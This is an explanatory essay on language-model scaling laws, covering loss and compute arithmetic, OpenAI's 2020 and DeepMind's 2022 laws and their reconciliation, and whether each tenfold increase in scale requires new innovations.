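# Scaling laws and whether each tenfold increase in scale needs new innovations

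## What scaling laws claim

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set during training. To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of small networks, measure the error of each and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to predict the error of networks that would be too expensive to train as an experiment. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build these models have increased their spending on training many times over because they expect the curves to hold.

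A common objection to scaling laws is that the curves hold only if each tenfold increase in scale comes with new innovations. This objection can mean several things, and whether it is right depends on which one is meant and on what the formulas predict.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model takes in passages from a huge body of text and code and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm called the optimiser then changes the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, so that the token that did come next would get a slightly higher probability another time. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained further in conversation or problem-solving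 is called a base model.

The measure of success is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Each word counts as one token, and the first word is given. With invented probabilities, a model might give "really" 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.39 and 4.61, which add up to about 9.90. The loss is their average over the three tokens, 3.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 27, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. If a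 better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.02 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 3.07 and the perplexity to 21.5.

Next-token prediction loss is hard to cheat. Beren's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that a model can do well on some other objectives, such as classification, without capturing much of the data's structure. A model can lower its next-token loss only by predicting tokens better, so it can keep improving as long as the text contains patterns it has not yet learned.

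A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Beren notes that difficult mathematics often has a lower perplexity than a stranger's blog, because a textbook follows conventions while the blogger goes off on tangents about obscure people. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists it among the reasons why losses from different families of models are hard to compare. A fair comparison needs the same tokenizer and the same held-out text, which is text the developers kept out of training.

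### Parameters, tokens and compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to predict each token, and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is between the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so each used roughly 70 times the compute of the one before.

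"Ten times the scale" is ambiguous under this rule. Training a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and a hundred times if the text also increases ten times. A laboratory with ten times the compute budget can also split the increase, using about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for the budget, and it differs between the 2020 and 2022 laws. "Tenfold" below means ten times the compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, notes on a podcast in which OpenAI staff discussed that model's training, quotes OpenAI's rule that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase.

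### Power laws and the floor beneath them

On ordinary axes, a plot of loss against compute falls steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor, the points lie close to a straight line, and Goldstein, in *scaling laws*, describes the same pattern over many orders of magnitude for parameters and for tokens. A straight line on such axes is the mark of a power law:

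L = k × C^(−α)

A scaling law for compute has the form L = kC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, k is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log C, so plotting log L against log C gives a straight line with slope −α. Multiplying C by a fixed factor multiplies L by another fixed factor, whatever the starting value of C.

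In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found an exponent close to 0.05 for compute. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor x for which x^(−0.05) = 1/2, so x = 2²⁰, or about a million.

Forethought takes this as a sign of severe diminishing returns. It argues that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, and that computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows that fast. The arithmetic is correct, but this definition of accuracy is more open to question because the loss is already a logarithm. Cutting the loss by 11%, from 3.00 to 2.67, lowers the perplexity by 28%, from 20.1 to 14.5. Neither percentage measures how useful the improvement is in practice.

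A pure power law also has the loss heading for zero, and no model can get there. Even a perfect reader could not be sure that the speaker who really likes something likes chocolate. The part of the loss that no model could remove is the irreducible loss, written E, and the formula becomes:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

Both versions in the table start at a loss of 3.00 and have an exponent of 0.05. The right-hand column assumes an irreducible loss of 1.50, which is also an invented figure.

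| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

Without the irreducible floor, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by 11%. With the floor, the first tenfold increase cuts the total loss by 5.4%, the third by 4.8%, and the seventh, which follows a millionfold increase, by only 3.6%. The curve therefore flattens on logarithmic axes, although the reducible part of the loss still shrinks by 11% each time.

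A bend in the line could mean that training has begun to go wrong at large scale, or only that the model is nearer the floor. Forethought observes that the compute curve from the 2022 law is not quite straight on logarithmic axes and interprets this as scaling even worse than a power law. That is true of the total loss, but an ordinary power law plus a constant floor produces the same shape. Telling the two explanations apart requires a value for E, which researchers get from the same fit.

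The floor is also unknown for the data that matter most. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists the "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of loss as a measure. He expects smaller gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, but gives no measurement to support this. A comment under the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites a 2020 paper with slight evidence for this effect. In that paper, models retrained as classifiers kept improving while their original loss approached its constant.

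Researchers were looking for such regularities before large language models existed. According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Banko and Brill reported in 2001 that error in choosing between easily confused words fell as a power law in the amount of training data, and Amodei and colleagues found a similar pattern for speech recognition in 2016. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, then measured power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In their results, better architectures lowered the error without making the power law steeper. In 2020, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a formula for predicting error from model size and data size together. In his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld notes that later theory explained the power law but not why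 error levels off.

### Loss and abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people want working code, correct proofs and useful answers. That these will also come with scale is a separate prediction. Gwern's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, makes a strong version of this prediction, that networks that absorb more data and compute go on to show new abilities. OpenAI made the same prediction when it released GPT-4.5, saying that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities" (quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*).

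The fitted formulas do not include this second prediction. Beren argues that clear scaling laws exist only for how loss on held-out text depends on model size and the amount of training data, when all the text comes from one fixed source, and that people apply the term well beyond what the evidence supports. Even Pachocki, who advocates loss as a measure of general intelligence, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

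Beren also suggests a reason why the two might diverge. A model learns the common patterns in its data before the rare ones. In text scraped from the web, the common patterns include the style of internet forums and celebrity gossip, while serious mathematics is rare. At small scale, almost any improvement in predicting web text helps with everything. At large scale, most of the remaining improvement may have little to do with mathematics, so mathematical ability still rises, but very slowly. A laboratory can avoid this by training on more mathematics, which lets a much smaller model learn the wanted patterns. If that account is right, a model can gain abilities from a change of data with no increase in scale, and comparisons between old and new models will overstate the effect of scale because some of the gains came from better text.

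### Who says that each step needs an innovation

Among laboratory leaders, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has come closest to saying that each tenfold increase in scale needs new innovations. In *Demis Hassabis* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, if scaling works, DeepMind had not immediately made its Gemini model ten times bigger. Hassabis first cited the limit on how much compute fits in one data centre and the difficulty of spreading a run across several. He added that scaling laws "don't just work by magic". Hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training, have to change with size, and "various innovations are going in all the time with each new scale". He said that forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead sometimes fail, so a laboratory needs runs of intermediate size to correct its settings so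 that the law continues to hold. He therefore thought that one order of magnitude was about the most to attempt between generations.

Hassabis described what DeepMind does at each scale and said the adjustments were meant to keep the loss on its predicted line. He did not say that a tenfold step requires an innovation. He added that one can often forecast the training loss, but that the abilities one cares about "sometimes don't follow". He called whether scaling would hit a wall an empirical question. He said DeepMind put half its effort into scale and half into invention, and his "loose" bet was that both were necessary.

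Other leaders have said things that resemble or contradict the claim. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the podcast that Lockwood quotes that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack of systems as GPT-4, and that he needed better fault tolerance for the next tenfold step. He was describing what the training systems need, and did not say that the learning method had stopped working. Mark Chen, also of OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company can predict the results of a tenfold improvement in compute and efficiency. Because he counts efficiency gains as part of the step, it is unclear from his answer how much of the forecast depends on new ideas.

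The debate intensified in late 2024, after press reports that larger models were disappointing their makers. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off but said it could come at any time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, declared a return to an age of discovery. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes all three. Jack Clark of Anthropic granted that larger models were improving less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling was continuing because of new techniques for using compute while a model is running (quoted in Willison 2024).

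None of these people says that every tenfold increase requires a new innovation. That claim seems to condense several weaker statements, though someone may have made it in a less prominent place. It would also be an odd claim for a believer in scaling to make, because it largely contradicts the idea that scale brings reliable gains. AI researcher Jason Wei's lecture slides contrast scaling with its opposite, in which each improvement "requires ingenuity on a new axis".

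### Four claims under one wording

The weaker statements are about different things, so evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. In the table, "recipe" means everything about training except its size: the architecture, data mixture, optimiser, hyperparameters and schedules.

| Claim | What it holds | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe claim | The training recipe must change at each tenfold increase, or the run fails or underperforms. | A tenfold larger run with the old recipe breaks down or ends above its forecast loss. | Such a run ends on the forecast curve. |
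| Input claim | An input, above all text, runs short, so further scale needs a substitute. | Large runs miss their forecast for want of fresh text, and only a substitute closes the gap. | Laboratories find enough text, or repeated text works nearly as well. |
| Returns claim | The same recipe keeps working, but its gains become too small for their cost. | Laboratories that have the chips and the text turn down a larger run because it would not pay. | Each larger model earns or saves more than its extra cost. |
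| Limits claim | Some abilities do not come from scale at all and need a different method. | An ability stays flat over several tenfold steps while the loss falls, then appears under another method at modest scale. | The ability appears in a larger model with the same method. |

Whether each tenfold increase in scale needs a new recipe depends largely on what counts as a change. Any large run needs a new learning rate, and if that counts as an innovation, the claim is true but trivial. Beren names five conditions for scaling to succeed: a suitable objective, rich enough data, an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, an optimiser that keeps making progress, and the engineering to run it all. Failure on any one stops the gains. But in the same account, once researchers had met these conditions well enough, smooth scaling followed across orders of magnitude, which suggests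 that the major innovations made many tenfold increases possible and that each increase didn't need new ones. There are few direct tests, because a laboratory with a better recipe has no reason to spend a fortune on the old one. The difference between the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 recipes therefore shows very little about whether GPT-4's recipe would have failed.

Sutskever is the best-known source of the input claim. According to Bell's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, he told a research conference that pretraining as people know it would end, because there is only one internet and its text is not growing. OpenAI's staff made a milder claim in the podcast that Lockwood quotes. They said that compute had been their main limit up to GPT-4, and that from GPT-4.5 on, data had become the tighter limit for some purposes. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak)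 training scaling laws* explains that a scaling law becomes useless, but not false, if nobody can supply the inputs the formula requires. It is false if loss begins to depend on compute in some other way. The same commenter expects the supply of text to be somewhat limiting at the compute of 2026 and severely limiting by 2028 to 2030.

The claim that scaling brings poor returns is consistent with the scaling law holding, since an exponent of 0.05 implies small gains from large increases in compute. Forethought makes the fullest case for this claim and also supplies the main reply, which is that financial value may rise much faster than any technical score, so scaling could still be good business even if loss falls only slightly. The behaviour of laboratories is ambiguous evidence. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than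 GPT-4.5, and attributes this to OpenAI being short of chips and having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If so, OpenAI chose a better investment over more pretraining, which does not show that more pretraining would have been a bad one.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The argument is that people learn from much less experience than language models do. According to the article, a teenager can pass a driving test after some 50 hours at the wheel, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever dates the age of scaling to 2020 to 2025 and expects another age of research to follow.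 About a year earlier, he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. Hassabis partly agrees with them. He told Patel that large models were necessary for general intelligence but probably not sufficient, and would need planning and search on top.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes the other side in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says three fundamentals are already in place: the transformer (the standard architecture for language models), pretraining at scale, and reasoning. The third complicates both positions, because reasoning models owe their abilities partly to reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. One can call that a new method, as the limits claim requires, or one more thing to scale. The limits claim is also the hardest of the four to refute,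 because even if a larger model gains one ability through scale, a sceptic can always name another that has not yet arrived.

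## The laws of 2020 and 2022

The exponent of 0.05 in the examples above comes from experiments that OpenAI published in January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least three points of "karma" from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full collection of about 23 billion.

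Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. In each step, the model processed a batch of about half a million tokens of text, and the optimiser then updated the parameters once. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, followed the same schedule in every run. This schedule, which turned out to matter a good deal, raised the rate over the first 3,000 steps, a phase called warmup, and then gradually lowered it to zero.

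### OpenAI's law and its advice

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, text and compute. Ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16% (an exponent of 0.076) when only the number of parameters limited the model. Ten times the text cut it by 20% (an exponent of 0.095) when only the amount of text was limiting. Ten times the compute, optimally allocated, cut it by 11% (an exponent of 0.050). The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter law over six. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end. They noted that the loss must flatten before reaching zero, but their formulas have no term for a minimum loss.

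The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. This suggested that a laboratory could enlarge a model without redesigning it. The team did switch to a different optimiser for models above a billion parameters, but only to save memory.

The advice on how to use more compute had the most influence. In the fits, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. It should also stop training long before the model stops improving.

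*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd beside the exponents, since text has a larger exponent than parameters and so seems the better buy. But the exponent of 0.095 describes a model that trains on a limited text until it improves no further. Dividing up a compute budget is a different problem, in which text is plentiful and the choice is how long to train. For that problem the researchers fitted another formula, in which N is the number of parameters, S the number of steps, and N₀ and S₀ are constants:

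L = (N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

The exponent for steps is ten times the exponent for parameters. The part of the loss that comes from short training therefore shrinks much faster with more steps than the part that comes from small model size shrinks with more parameters, so extra compute helps most when it is used to add parameters. The best number of steps barely grew with compute (the fitted exponent was 0.03), and most of the additional text went into larger batches.

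OpenAI's GPT-3, released later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. It was more than a hundred times larger than the biggest model used to fit the 2020 curve. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), that curve directly shaped GPT-3, and flagship models followed the same advice for the next two years. Gopher, which DeepMind presented in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

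### DeepMind's three estimates

In March 2022 a team at DeepMind estimated the best split between parameters and text again and got a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the split in three ways.

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained each size of model four times, with the longest run sixteen times the length of the shortest, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and how much text it had used.

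For another estimate, the team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. Because each budget was fixed, larger models were trained on less text. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models that have seen too little text on the other. The bottom of the valley marks the best model size for that budget, and a line through the nine bottoms shows how the best size grows with compute.

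For the last estimate they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from limited training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for text | Tokens for a model of 175 billion parameters |
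|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.7 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.3 trillion |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 12.0 trillion |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (GPT-3 used 0.3 trillion) |

In all three estimates, parameters and text grow at nearly the same rate. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents when the team repeated it on another collection of web text and on computer code. Small differences in the exponents become large when extrapolated far, and in the last column the formula gives about three times as much text as the other two methods. By all three estimates, GPT-3 was trained on less than a tenth of the text that suited its size.

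For Gopher, the formula's size term is 406.4 divided by (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 406.4/7,799, which is 0.052. The text term is 410.7 divided by (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 410.7/1,635, which is 0.251. Limited text therefore added nearly five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did. The table gives the same calculation for three other models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Loss by the formula |
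|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

DeepMind fitted the constants to its own text and tokenizer, so the figures for the other laboratories' models only illustrate the effect of the split. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG took about 70% more compute than Gopher, but the formula predicts almost no gain from the extra compute.

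### Gopher against Chinchilla

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of the range, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text. They count the two compute budgets as equal, but estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla may have had a small advantage.

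The smaller model won almost everywhere. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 64 examples given) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 29.5 | 43.6 |
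| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average also beat the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The team put less weight on the Pile result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test passages.

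The two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer, a changed mixture of sources and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In a trial with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and the more precise storage together clearly lowered the loss, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison because both of its models were trained with the same settings. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 law recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and the training-curve method about 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

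Gopher's budget was also about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so the forecast held over more than two orders of magnitude. However, it predicted only which model would perform better, and the comparison rests on just two large runs. The researchers also saw a slight bend in their curves, which suggested that the best model for a very large budget might be smaller still.

By using the same amount of compute differently, DeepMind got a better model that was also four times smaller and so cheaper to run. But training larger models this way requires much more data. By the training-curve method, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, fifteen times what Chinchilla used.

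### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used the loss at earlier points to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. But partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. OpenAI's estimates therefore made shorter runs look worse than they were. The DeepMind team also noted that most of OpenAI's models were small, many with under 100 million parameters, whereas most of its own had over 500 million.

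Later experiments contradicted this plausible explanation. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* recounts how two teams examined the differences one at a time in 2024. Porian and colleagues found that even a constant learning rate reproduces the Chinchilla split. A badly matched learning-rate schedule does raise the loss, as DeepMind's own trials had shown, but it did not cause the disagreement. Porian's team traced the disagreement to three other things: OpenAI had left the output layer out of its compute count, used too long a warmup for small models, and not tuned the optimiser's settings separately for each model size. Pearce and Song pointed to a related omission, that OpenAI had counted parameters without the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary.

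These omissions mattered much more for small models than for large ones. OpenAI's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. One of its small models had 2 layers and a width of 128, so it represented each token by 128 numbers. By OpenAI's formula it had about 0.4 million parameters, but its embedding table held another 6.4 million, sixteen times as many. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embeddings added only about 5%. The output layer has the same dimensions as the embedding table, so leaving out its compute distorted the compute figures for small models to a similar degree. Because the errors were large for small models and slight for large ones, they changed the slope of the fitted line.

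OpenAI had a sensible reason for leaving embedding parameters out of its count of model size. When Kaplan and colleagues included them, the trend became murkier, because models with different numbers of layers no longer fell on one line. Excluding them gave a much cleaner law for the loss, but also contributed to the wrong advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data.

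The learning-rate warmup had a similar effect. It lasted 3,000 steps, which at half a million tokens per step used about 1.6 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion, so its best run would have ended before the learning rate had finished rising. This made small models seem to need more text than they actually did, so the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with scale than it did. After these corrections, OpenAI's experimental setup gives almost exactly DeepMind's result.

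DeepMind's work needed a correction too. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data in 2024 and found a numerical fault in the formula method. The fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values met the program's default test for stopping. The published uncertainty was suspiciously small. When the team refitted the formula to random subsets of its runs, the exponent for parameters moved by only about 0.001, against 0.07 for the fixed-budget method. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that the DeepMind team acknowledged the mistake and that the corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. This agreement strengthens the case for growing parameters and text together. The losses of 1.99 and 1.94 worked out above come from the uncorrected constants, so they are approximate.

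These errors became a minor scandal in 2026. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI, called the 2020 problem a bug, and a widely shared Chinese article turned this into a story of a trillion dollars of wasted compute. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Almeida admits that he missed the problem too and asks only for a corrective note on the original paper. Problems with scaling-law research extend beyond these two papers. According to the same account, *(Mis)Fitting*, the survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that the fits are extremely sensitive to choices of method and that most papers omit details needed to reproduce them.

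Laboratories soon moved away from the Chinchilla split as well, because it minimizes loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects hundreds of millions of requests a day saves money by training a smaller model for longer than the 2022 law prescribes. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the usual rule, this took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla used, for a model about a ninth of the size.

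### Tuning at small scale

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models misled OpenAI because researchers had not tuned them enough, and that small experiments can still be trusted. The team, from Meta and New York University, fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 and 134 million, and tested them on one of 268 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single chip, so the team could try hundreds of combinations of hyperparameters at each size.

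With 4 combinations per size, the losses showed no scaling law. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other refinements made an existing law more accurate. For example, letting the learning rate decline during training reduced the squared error of the forecast by 98%. The team also compared six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, because a way of counting can predict the loss well and still skew the recommended split, as it did in 2020.

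Good hyperparameter settings are harder to find for small models than for larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With so few trials, most of the small models end up well above their best loss, each by a different amount, and this scatter hides the trend line. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters independently affect the result near the optimum, and this number fell towards one as models grew.

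Their conclusions are limited because their largest model had about a thousandth of Gopher's parameters and, as the researchers warn, small errors compound when one extrapolates the loss. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which design is better and how its advantage changes with size. They tested this approach on a question that took the field years to settle, whether the transformer layers that rescale internal numbers should come before or after the main operations. In their small experiments, putting these layers first worked better as models grew.

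### What this means for the recipe claim

OpenAI's fits count against the strong claim that every tenfold increase in scale needs a changed recipe. One architecture followed a smooth curve over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with its shape varied freely and its learning-rate schedule unchanged. Better tuning of the small models would have changed the slope, but the trend did not break down at any tenfold step.

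The mistaken split is better evidence for the claim. Suppose a laboratory starts at 10²¹ FLOP with 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, a good split for that budget, and then increases its compute tenfold three times. Under the published 2022 formula, following the 2020 advice gives a loss about 0.02 higher after the first step, 0.04 after the second and 0.05 after the third than increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. A flaw in the recipe that is harmless at the scale where researchers fitted it can therefore do more harm with every step. This kind of flaw raised the loss of GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG.

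Even so, one correction removed the penalty for all later increases in scale, and the same correction improved a model at 10²¹ FLOP, far below the frontier. The laboratories needed a better measurement, which they could have made in 2020 with the models they already had. This fits Hassabis's remark that intermediate runs let a laboratory correct its settings as it goes, but it does not support the idea that each new order of magnitude requires an invention.

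Lourie and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion. If sensitivity to hyperparameters keeps falling, slightly wrong settings should do less harm in a larger run, and they expect a configuration found at small scale to transfer with a little adjustment. Researchers have also worked out rules for that adjustment, such as parameterising a network so that the best settings stay the same at every size. None of this addresses failures that appear only in very large runs, such as hardware faults, which experiments on a 268-million-parameter model could not reveal.

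### Poor returns from a reliable law

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox* for Forethought, calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He criticises both the small exponent and the way people read the charts. The lines in OpenAI's famous 2020 plots run from one corner to the other only because the axes have been cropped to fit them. The horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude of resources, while the vertical axes cover only about half an order of magnitude of loss.

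Ord then considers whether better algorithms solve this problem. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that each year training compute grew about fourfold and algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three, which together increased effective compute about twelvefold. But he argues that better algorithms change only the constant in front of the power law, not the exponent, so the next gain in quality still requires a huge increase in resources. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better architectures lowered the error without steepening the curve, which supports his argument.

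The Chinchilla correction is a partial exception, because this change of method did improve the exponent. Under the 2020 advice, the amount of training text grows as compute to the power 0.27. By the 2022 formula, the text term of the loss then shrinks only as compute to the power −0.076 (0.27 × 0.28), and it eventually dominates the reducible loss. Under the 2022 split of compute between model size and text, the terms for both shrink at about the power −0.15, which roughly doubles the exponent for very large runs. This is a special case because the gain came from correcting a mistake in the old split, and there may be no other mistakes of that size left to correct.

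The returns also look better when loss is measured from the floor. Ord's figure of a millionfold increase in compute to halve the loss comes from the 2020 law, which has no floor. For the 2022 formula, Lourie and colleagues show that, with the best split, the loss above the floor is a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β). With DeepMind's constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. This is far less than a millionfold increase, but compute still grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the improvement.

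The other reply to Ord is that equal steps in loss need not be equal steps in usefulness. Chinchilla gives some evidence for this. By the formula, its loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but it gave 19% fewer wrong answers on MMLU and 23% fewer on BIG-bench, and did no better on PIQA. Other changes to the model account for part of the difference, and two models cannot establish a general relation.

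Ord largely accepts this point and uses it to explain why the laws so impressed Sutskever and Amodei. They saw that a big company could afford thousands of times more compute than the largest experiment so far had used, to build a technology that might replace much of human labour. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, likewise argues that progress has remained economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Lu interprets "compute" in the laws as an abstract quantity of work, so the practical burden of a step depends on more than the amount of compute.

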